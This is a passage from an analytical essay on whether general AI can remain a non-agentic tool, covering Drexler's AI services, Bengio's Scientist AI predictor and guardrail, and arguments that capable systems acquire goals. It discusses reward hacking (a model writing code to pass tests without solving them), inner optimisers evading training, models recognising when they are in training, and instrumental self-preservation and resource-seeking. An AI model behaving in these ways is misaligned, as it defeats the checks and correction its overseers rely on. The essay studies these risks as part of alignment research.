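Much of the rest of Yudkowsky's reply reasonably answers Karnofsky's criticism of the institute but doesn't address whether a general system can remain a tool. He observed that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other prominent researchers had not considered tool AI the obvious solution, that building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a safe agent, and that the world needs full-time specialists in such questions. More relevant is his observation that most software never asks permission. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. This counts against Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would be a tool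 by default, but not against his claim that it could be one.

In the comments, Karnofsky made his proposal more specific. A program would compute the best policy for AIXI, the ideal learning agent, and print the policy without following it. People would then question the program about the policy's effects and adjust it until it looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI offers no obvious way to ask about the outside world, because it predicts only its own future inputs, using a vast mixture of programs whose internal representations nobody can interpret. People can now easily put such questions to language models in ordinary words. It is harder to establish whether the answers reflect the calculation that produced the plan, and a fluent explanation is not enough to show that they do.

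### A collection of services

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both discussing a single very capable program, but Drexler proposed that general intelligence could belong to a collection of programs, which he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources and then finishes. Some services develop new services, so the collection can extend itself to any task that people want done. Drexler counts the collection as generally intelligent even though no single service needs to do everything or have long-range goals. Some services may be agents, such as a program that drives a car, but their goals are as limited as their tasks.

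A service can have broad knowledge and still perform a bounded task. Drexler's example is translation, which improves with knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry but ends when the text is translated. He also argued that strong optimisation tends to keep a service on its task, because time spent on anything else lowers its score. Well-optimised components, he wrote, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." His argument holds only if the task is bounded and the score penalises wasted resources. A service tasked with raising a company's profits indefinitely would have many reasons to gather power.

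Drexler discusses biomedical research in response to the worry that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. His scheme for engineering design can be applied to a new drug for kidney disease. A conversational service asks a drug company what it wants, including which side effects patients would tolerate and whether the drug must be a pill. A second service turns the answers into a technical specification that requires the molecule to block a certain protein, not harm the heart and survive the stomach. A third proposes molecules, while others predict how well each would bind and how toxic it would be. The third service uses these results to propose better candidates. Rival services look for flaws in the leading ones, and a laboratory system makes and tests those that pass.

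If none of the services can predict whether a molecule will build up in the liver, a development service trains a model for that task, tests it and adds it to the collection. Managers decide how much to spend, regulators decide whether to allow a trial in patients, and doctors and patients decide whether to use the drug. The people and the company hold the aim of treating kidney disease for the whole ten years or so, and the service that proposes molecules can work without any aim of getting the drug to a pharmacy.

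### Ngo's objections and Drexler's later position

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

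Many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how services would share that work. In the drug example, a good chemist's understanding of the disease affects every stage, and much of it would never appear in a written specification. Ngo added that systems that learn how to divide work internally usually outperform those whose divisions people design. If many services need the same abilities, it takes less work to build those abilities once, in a system that can learn new tasks quickly.

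Someone or something also has to coordinate the services. Ngo expected companies to remove people from this role once their decisions no longer improved on the AI's. An AI coordinator would need broad knowledge and planning skill and would have to follow projects for a long time, so it would be much less bounded than a translator. It might receive an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, but he argued in his report that people can keep strategic decisions without losing much, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. That is plausible for a board's yearly decisions, but less so for the thousands of small choices that determine how a project turns out.

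Four years after his report, Drexler reviewed it in light of language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems, but a single model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a unified system would be needlessly complicated, and that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought and would probably be built. But he thought the models also supported his view, because they had learned an enormous amount without acting or pursuing any goal. Ngo was therefore right that a single system would have broad abilities. His further expectation that such a system would have open-ended goals did not follow, and the early language models were evidence against it.

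Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, emphasizes separate roles more than separate programs. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because animals without one left no descendants, whereas developers select AI systems for being useful. The default result, he argues, is "responsive agency", or applying intelligence to a task when someone assigns one. For large projects, he recommends that some systems propose plans, people choose among them, other systems carry out limited parts, and still others monitor the results.

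The title is stronger than the argument. Drexler accepts that imitation of the people in their training text, reinforcement learning, or economic pressure can lead systems to behave in goal-directed and even self-preserving ways. He regards such behavior as an avoidable risk, not a consequence of intelligence. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence brings a survival drive. It is less reassuring about the systems people will build, since developers already use reinforcement learning and face economic pressure.

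### Barak's forklift

In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". The computer scientist Boaz Barak had illustrated the same idea in "GPT as an 'Intelligence Forklift'" (2023). A forklift gives its driver far more than human strength, but it has no preference about where the crates go. A language model can likewise supply intelligence for its user's purposes. Barak allowed that the driver could itself be an AI system, and claimed only that the intelligence and the goals need not be in the same system.

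One objection is that this separation may be very easy to undo. Commenters on Karnofsky's objection had already pointed out that people can use tools to build agents. If the model supplies nearly all the intelligence, the driver can be a short scaffold that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. Barak's picture remains accurate in this case, but the model and scaffold together are an agent, and we can infer little about what they will do from the fact that an idle forklift is harmless.

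The comparison with a forklift also fails in one respect. A forklift's strength contains no information about anyone's purposes, but a language model has learned from text by and about people who pursue goals, and a prompt can lead it to act like such a person. Developers have since also trained models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, as the essayist Gwern Branwen had expected. A model trained this way still waits for an instruction, but the model itself can then keep to an aim over hundreds of steps and recover from mistakes.

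### The products of 2026

Karnofsky's description fits a chat assistant fairly well, since the assistant gives advice and the user decides what to do with it. But an assistant cannot show the calculation behind its answer in a form that people can check, as Google Maps can by showing the distance and traffic behind each score. The second step, presenting the result to the user, isn't neutral either, because developers trained the assistant partly on which replies people preferred. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Drexler warned about, an output shaped by its effect on the reader.

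A coding agent runs the commands it chooses, which is the second step that Karnofsky wanted programmers to leave out. Often the same model powers the agent and a product that only gives answers, and a user can make the agent ask for approval before each command. This supports Karnofsky's claim that calculation and execution are separable. But joining them takes little work, and approval becomes a formality on large jobs, because nobody could carefully consider every step in converting a 500,000-line program.

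Drexler's model is right that most tasks are limited but wrong that specialized systems would perform them. Companies divide large jobs among many AI workers, with some writing and others checking, but the workers are often copies of one general model with different instructions. The coordinator, the role that worried Ngo, may be another copy. Barak's forklift analogy fits the way companies sell access to these models better than it fits the finished agents. In both cases, the goal usually comes from a customer. A coding agent may work on a fault through many failed attempts without help, but it doesn't normally go looking for another company's software to repair.

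## Scientist AI: a design for a general predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build a system whose core only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which would have contained a planner, the core wouldn't compare actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes this design under the name Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. People could use the system to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, or research safer superintelligence. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the predictor in mathematical detail and argues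 that it would be safe.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (roughly, the actions open to a system). They aim to raise intelligence while limiting the other two. Like Drexler, they think that reinforcement learning and imitating the people in the training text can each lead language models to pursue goals that nobody specified.

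### Claims, facts and probabilities

The text that trains a language model mixes true statements with lies, jokes and guesses. For Scientist AI, software would first convert each item into one of two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven theorem. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would be recorded as a statement on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, and that record is true whether or not the claim is. Nearly all ordinary text would become communication acts. The conversion should also make the predictor less likely to copy bad behaviour described in its training text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour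 makes a model more likely to reproduce it.

The predictor learns to estimate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement once all the evidence has changed some initial probability:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

- y is the statement in question, and x is the context that comes with the question.
- D_n is the training data, a fixed set of n records.
- P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before any data. It favours causal explanations with short descriptions.
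- P_n is the posterior.

Suppose the prior probability that a supplement improves sleep is 20%. Its maker's website says it does, but the maker would say so with probability 95% if the supplement worked and 80% if it didn't, so the claim raises the probability only to 23%. Then a clinical trial reports a benefit, which would happen with probability 80% if the supplement worked and 5% if it didn't. This raises the probability to 83%. The predictor uses both reports as evidence without having to believe or repeat either.

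Training adjusts a neural network, Q, to reduce an error measure, J, that is zero only when Q gives the posterior for every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, but not on the answers' effects, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

The network has few factual records to learn from on most questions about people and politics. The designers therefore require it, whenever it explains why someone claimed X, to consider the statement "X is true" and assign it a probability. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that verified theorems and program outputs matter mainly because they teach the network what a factual statement looks like. People can then ask about psychology in the same form.

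This seems to be one of the least certain steps in the design. A network could distinguish the two forms in mathematics and still treat "X is true" as "most sources say X" in politics. Bengio and colleagues answer that true explanations fit the data better, because a single fact can account for what many people say in many places. They present this as an assumption that experiments should test.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements. A second trained model, the explainer, therefore proposes a few intermediate statements relevant to the question. These help the predictor answer it, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. Only the predictor estimates how likely each statement is.

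### One question from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a certain antibiotic is dangerous for people who take a certain blood thinner. With invented numbers, the question would pass through the system like this:

1. The scaffold turns the question into a factual statement, "taking these drugs together often causes serious bleeding", and adds the doses as context.
2. The explainer proposes an intermediate statement, "the antibiotic slows the breakdown of the blood thinner".
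3. The predictor gives the intermediate statement a probability of 0.9. It gives the original statement 0.8 if the intermediate one is true and 0.1 if it is false. The answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. A real system would average over several sets of intermediate statements.
4. The scaffold asks the same predictor how likely some specified harm is if the system releases this answer, and how likely it is if the system releases nothing. This check is the guardrail.
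5. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by less than a threshold, α, the pharmacist sees the 73% and can also see the intermediate statements. Otherwise the system returns "no prediction".

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If someone asked how to make a nerve agent, the predictor might put the probability of a mass poisoning at 1 in 10,000 without an answer and 1 in 1,000 with one. The log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 for the increase would block the answer even though a poisoning remains unlikely. People have to choose which harm the predictor assesses and where to set the threshold.

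The guardrail selects outputs by their consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the guardrail follows a rule that people wrote and can inspect. The guardrail also lets the system handle self-fulfilling predictions by estimating what would be true if the system released a given answer.

### Training that ignores consequences

The main requirement on training is consequence invariance, which means that the actual or expected effects of a released prediction must not affect how the predictor is rewarded or penalised, or which version developers keep.

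Suppose a company trains two versions of an economic forecaster, publishes both sets of forecasts for a year, and keeps the version whose forecasts came true more often. If that version's recession forecasts helped cause the recessions, the company has unintentionally selected it for its influence. Consequence invariance would require the company to choose by how well each version fits a fixed set of past data.

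The predictor can still learn about consequences. The rule allows training to penalise it for misjudging how many people would stay at home after a forecast of snow, but not to reward it for keeping them there. Developers can also record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run, as evidence like any other record. Taken literally, the rule is demanding for a commercial product. Bengio and colleagues don't want the results of deployment to shape the choice of future predictors, so a company that dropped a version because customers disliked its answers would arguably break the rule.

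They also define consequence invariance mathematically. Suppose possible futures that were equally probable beforehand are swapped, while the past stays the same. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the predictor that results from the swap exactly as it treated the original. A training process that favoured one of two such futures would fail, because swapping them would change which predictor it favoured.

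In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with a goal could push the number towards +10 from both sides. A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't, because any pull towards +10 on one side of zero must come with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. But it could push the number towards zero, since swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. So consequence invariance protects only against goals that some swap would change. Bengio and colleagues also leave open exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain one.

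Even if training is consequence-invariant, the predictor it produces may not be. A partly trained network will almost certainly make errors that favour some futures over others, so the designers need a further argument that these errors won't combine into something dangerous.

### The 2026 bound

For this argument, a predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The posterior supplies the probabilities in this comparison. The theorem states that, at every step of training:

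probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Defining the two factors starts with sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training error J.

- R_shell describes networks before training, when their internal numbers are random. It is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

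If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. Training always leaves the predictor in some band, and in every band the dangerous fraction is at most the product of these two factors, C_bad × R_shell, so the overall probability can't be higher. Proving this bound is easier than showing that the factors are small.

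Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at the start. This might take 100 wrongly approved replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

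They say that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small only because it assumes independence, and neural networks often repeat the same mistake. A predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason, and the dangerous fraction could then be close to one in a hundred. Such a predictor would be dangerous by their definition without having a goal. In an appendix, they acknowledge that dangerous predictors can become much less rare if harmful errors line up with ways predictors can easily vary without much change in J.

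The designers expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if, at a given level of error, the networks it finds most easily are dangerous more often than random ones. The designers suggest checking whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of its adjustments, predicts which networks are dangerous.

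Researchers can't calculate either factor directly in practice. They could show that R_shell is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that it is small. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a seriously harmful outcome would be "astronomically unlikely". The theorem supports this claim only for someone who already accepts that the product of the two factors is very small.

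Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the trained system will be too. This fits the 2025 claim that Scientist AI gets safer with more computing power. But the result describes the limit, which real training doesn't reach. It also assumes that the risks from answers that pass the guardrail don't add up to a large one over time, and the designers say developers would have to check this for each use.

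### What the safety argument excludes

The argument covers only misalignment that arises within the predictor. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude several other sources of harm:

- misuse by people who deploy an honest predictor for harmful purposes;
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computation;
- agents that people build on top of the predictor;
- hazards that the training data don't reveal, because the posterior would miss them too;
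- deliberate manipulation of the data, the prior or the questions;
- interactions between several predictors.

Some of these risks are large. Bengio said in the interview that a small group using AI to seize power is now probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. The bound does not prevent such a group from using the predictor.

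### Whether the system would be capable enough

One objection is that AI systems have to run experiments, ask questions and use tools to be competitive. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science, so laboratories that let their systems explore will stay ahead. It also argues that a system cannot learn what causes what if it never acts.

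Bengio and colleagues reply in an appendix that scaffold code can act instead of the predictor. The code can search the web, query a database or run a simulation, then give the predictor the results as context. New documents are first converted into facts and communication acts. A tool call is acceptable only if it reduces the error on the current question and doesn't train the predictor to steer the world through its calls. If a trained component chooses the calls, its measure of success should be a lower J. The predictor can also train on records of past tool use to learn what a tool is likely to return.

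The predictor could also help to choose experiments. If two theories of a disease are equally probable, a blood test could settle the question if they imply opposite results, but it would not help to decide between them if they imply the same result. The scaffold could rank experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty, and the guardrail could block those likely to hurt people.

This is a plausible way to do research with a predictor that has no goals. But a system that picks experiments for the information they will bring is goal-directed. Once it can run them, it is an agent, and the safety argument doesn't cover agents. According to the appendix, training the predictor itself through interaction and feedback would also bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove. So the design may show that the part of a research system that understands the world can lack goals,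 but not that the complete system can.

Scientist AI might also lack practical skill. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, said that earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page until developers trained them to act. Bengio answered that Scientist AI could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. He expects it to be more capable than ordinary models because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causal relationships that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. These reasons may explain the companies' lack of interest, but they aren't evidence that the design would perform better.

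### Whether goals could form anyway

Training might still happen to produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues a goal. Consequence invariance removes one reason for such a process to appear, but it doesn't determine what kind of computation the network will use to fit the data.

Bengio and colleagues answer that an inner optimiser would have trouble staying hidden. If it worked through the explainer's intermediate statements, people could read those statements, and training would penalise inconsistent probabilities. If it bypassed them, it would have to give wrong answers to many safety questions, which would raise J. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

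The point about memory is weaker than it seems, because a goal stored in the network's fixed parameters would be present at every question. How heavily training penalizes hidden errors also depends on how often it tests for them. A predictor could slightly underestimate harm in a few thousand situations and still have an almost perfect average score if it was honest about nearly everything else. The design requires training to give safety questions a minimum total weight, but there are so many of these questions that any one may count for very little.

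Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. This is part of the wider problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI system to report what it internally represents as true. They claim to have solved this problem only in part. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

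The essay raises a different worry, that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with a plan that includes building an agent. The predictor only rates statements, so some other component or person would have to write the plan, and the guardrail would then estimate the harm it might cause. Whether this is enough depends on how well the predictor can foresee what the agent would do.

### What LawZero has built and tested

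No full-scale Scientist AI exists. The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion of text must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The mathematical argument holds only if developers train the predictor from scratch, which Bengio expects to cost billions of dollars at full scale. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more.

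Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two cheaper kinds of experiment. Researchers could train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. They could also continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and measure whether it became less deceptive without losing ability. The second approach lacks the mathematical guarantee. It had also run into a problem, because most of the openly available models that researchers tried did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind. Bengio suspected that their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks.

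In late November 2026, the only experiment on LawZero's research page was about existing language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of 8 to 32 billion parameter Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a chosen sentence. They either added random noise or switched off part of the activity, a technique called dropout that developers have used in training. The models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell dropout from noise. This suggests that a model might be able to recognise when it is in training, which matters for any safety test. But none of these models used Scientist AI's data or objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether the design makes a predictor more honest or preserves its capabilities.

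Wiblin also reports that critics worry Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio proposes building the guardrail first and using it to check the actions of other companies' agents. He thinks it would need less computation than a full system because it would specialise in predicting harm. An early version might not meet the conditions of the theorem, but companies could add it to the monitors they already use without changing how they train their agents.

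## The view that competence brings goal pursuit with it

Bengio's design keeps goals out of the part of a system that understands the world. Other researchers doubt that developers who aim for great general ability will end up with anything like this. They accept that intelligence and goal pursuit are different things, but argue that the methods that produce great general ability also tend to produce systems that push towards outcomes. This claim is stronger than the prediction that companies will build agents because customers want them, since it would also apply to a company trying to build something other than an agent.

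Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of this view. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things. They use "want" to mean that the AI reliably steers events towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

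### The argument from long tasks

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much. He replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. His argument has roughly these steps:

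1. Long, difficult tasks run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To complete such tasks reliably, a system has to get round each obstacle and then head for the same target again.
3. A system that reaches the same outcome from many starting points, despite many obstacles, behaves as if it wants that outcome.
4. Developers will keep training systems until they can complete long, difficult tasks.
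5. So developers will end up with systems that behave as if they want things.

Premise 1 is true of most work that involves markets, living things or other people. A biologist can't write a complete plan for a year of experiments, because each result changes what to try next and a plan that covered every possible result would be far too big. The premise is less convincing when the problem doesn't change. Someone looking for a proof reaches many dead ends, but the theorem stays the same, and they don't have to manage anything outside the search. So a system could do very hard intellectual work without being very good at handling a changing world.

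There is some evidence for premise 2. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes small, automatically generated tests of abilities that the researchers thought long tasks would require, such as persistence and adaptability. Models' scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These results are preliminary, and better models tend to be better at most things, so two scores can rise together even if neither ability depends on the other. The premise also requires the system to return to the same target, and a person or a scaffold could ensure this by restating the task at every step.

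Premise 3 is a definition, which Soares illustrates with a blender. Nobody would normally say a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, even if they knew nothing about how it worked. He also counts a chess program as wanting checkmate to some extent, since it gets there however its opponent moves. A commenter on the post objected that the program does nothing to stop you from flipping over the board.

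Both seem right about the chess program. It overcomes only the obstacles that a chess opponent can create, so a system wants something in Soares's sense only over some range of obstacles. A coding agent that deals with missing files and failed tests wants working code over that range, but it wouldn't necessarily resist a person who tried to switch it off. Soares expects a system with a general skill for removing obstacles to treat that person as one more obstacle. This is plausible if the skill is general, but completing long tasks of one kind doesn't show that it is.

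Developers are doing what premise 4 predicts. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the same supplement, cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR showing that the length of the tasks AIs could complete grew exponentially. Still, a company could sell advice about long tasks and leave the work to people. Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach could not achieve some results. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they suggest that curing ageing would take an AI dogged and strategic enough to develop a very deep understanding of biochemistry. Curing ageing would take persistence, but people and organisations could supply it. In Drexler's example of a kidney drug, the people and the company pursued the goal for ten years while each AI service did a limited job.

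Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system need not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. These wants used to lead to descendants, and the difference became obvious only when people invented birth control. An AI might likewise come to want things that merely accompanied success in training. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes wrote code to pass the tests without solving the problem. But passing tests is probably close to what the training rewarded, so this case shows a gap between what developers intended and what they rewarded. The birth control example is instead about a gap between what a process rewarded and what the resulting creature wants.

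### Gwern's argument from better learning

Soares's argument is about getting things done in the world, so it might not apply to a system that only answers questions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that even such a system would give better answers if it could act.

He begins with the commercial advantages of agents. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, the system can never run more than twice as fast, however much the program improves. The supervisor may also make the results worse. In chess events for teams of people and programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people left most of the play to the programs but still helped a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some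 as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

His second argument is that choosing what to learn makes learning more efficient. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose between 0 and 1, and a system has to find that dose to within a thousandth. If it learns from the results of randomly chosen doses, it will need about a thousand of them. If it can choose the doses, it can test 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten are enough. Real problems are rarely this simple, but Gwern collected many cases, mostly from about 2016 to 2022, in which neural networks did better once they could make such choices. Results from 2025 and 2026, several of them from the survey by Genewein and colleagues, fit the same pattern.

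| What the system chooses | Gwern's examples | Examples from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much to compute | Networks that spend longer on the hard parts of an input | Language models that reason at length before they answer |
| What to learn from | Networks that ask for the most informative examples | Models that produce training data for later models, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly already happening |
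| How to design programs | Networks that design other networks | AlphaEvolve, which found faster ways to multiply matrices and better chip circuits |
| What to try next | AlphaGo, which played against itself after learning from human games | Groups of AI agents that run tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs |

Gwern also argues, in what he calls a trivial proof, that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, so a developer with a fixed budget might still get a better system by building a tool.

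The examples support Gwern's claim that choice improves learning, but most of the choices in the table are very limited. A network that spends longer on a blurred photograph is acting in Gwern's sense, but it doesn't need a goal for what happens after it has labelled the photograph. AlphaEvolve repeatedly has language models propose programs, tests the programs automatically and builds on the ones that score well. It searches for a high score on a task that people set, and the search ends when they stop it. Gwern's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that the best learning systems will select computations and data by the results they produce, but much less reason to expect that they will have aims for the wider world, except where the best way to learn is to run experiments there.

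### Instrumental goals

Aims for the wider world matter because of an argument, made by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and developed by Nick Bostrom in 2012, that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental goals. A system with the goal of curing malaria and one with the goal of making paperclips can both do more if they stay in operation, keep their present goals, become more capable and gain resources. Neither needs to have any of these as a final goal.

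The argument applies only to a system that already has goals for the future. Suppose a system can make one paperclip a day, or spend its first day building a second machine and then make two a day. If its goal covers only today's paperclips, it will make one and not build the second machine. Building the machine raises the total from three to four over three days, and from 100 to 198 over a hundred days. Switching the system off tonight would not affect a goal that covers only today, but it would prevent nearly all the paperclips covered by a hundred-day goal.

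A predictor that its developers score against a fixed set of past data is like the first system, because nothing it does can raise its later scores. It would therefore be circular to argue that a general system will have goals because it will try to survive and gain resources.

Even goals that last for months may not lead a system to protect them. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post observed that many human wants come and go with circumstances, just as an apple pie business may open when pies are profitable and close when they aren't, without anyone fighting to keep it open. Another replied that such wants serve deeper ones, like money and status, which do persist. A later review of Soares's post adds that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that the second want could outweigh the first when they conflict. Instrumental goals therefore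 give a system reasons to act, but other reasons can outweigh them.

### The argument from coherence

Some writers have tried to show that any sufficiently capable system will have consistent goals, because a system without them would waste its resources. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a cent to exchange any drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea. A trader offers it cocoa for the tea and a cent, then coffee for the cocoa and a cent, then tea for the coffee and a cent. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with tea again, but three cents poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent has no money left. Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a money pump.

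The agent can avoid this by giving each drink a number, called its utility, and paying only for swaps that raise the number. Suppose tea is 3, coffee is 2 and cocoa is 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent can multiply each drink's utility by the probability of getting it and add the results. An even chance of tea or cocoa is then worth 2, the same as coffee for certain. An agent that always picks the option with the highest total is maximising expected utility.

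In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this pattern if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

- completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
- independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two it prefers;
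- continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gambles between X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

The coherence argument is that capable agents will not leave themselves open to exploitation, so they will come to maximise expected utility. Many people then infer that these agents will pursue goals and seek resources.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replied that the last inference fails, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take any policy, and define the utility of action a after history h as follows:

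U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise.

For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives the highest possible utility to whatever the policy does at each step. Even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Likewise, a tea drinker who keeps going round in circles might value doing so. We therefore cannot tell whether a system pursues goals in the ordinary sense just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

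*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but proposes that a system will look goal-directed when it is useful to model it as a utility maximiser. The twitching robot's utility function is useless as a description because it only lists the twitches, whereas "it prefers winning" is a short description of a chess engine that predicts a great deal. This gives us a way to recognise a goal-directed system, but it doesn't show that capable systems will be goal-directed.

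In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell assume that the agent values only the final state of the world, not anything that happens on the way. Shah's construction then fails, because the agent can't get utility just from making the right twitch, and coherence does restrict what it does. This is a good reason to take coherence seriously for agents that care about distant outcomes. But the theorem assumes that the agent cares about such outcomes, and the dispute is about whether a capable system would.

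Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that an agent with conflicting preferences is under pressure to correct them, even if an observer can always find some preferences that would fit its behaviour. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, still without morning classes. The program might value exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it really has preferences about money and gyms and applies them inconsistently, it or its makers have a reason to correct it. Grace thinks the corrected program would probably pursue much the same things with less waste, which would make it more goal-directed.

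This seems right for systems that already have something like preferences. Grace notes, however, that the pressure has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. A predictor like Bengio's may be such a system.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he checked the theorems that AI safety writers had cited and found none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such losses. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

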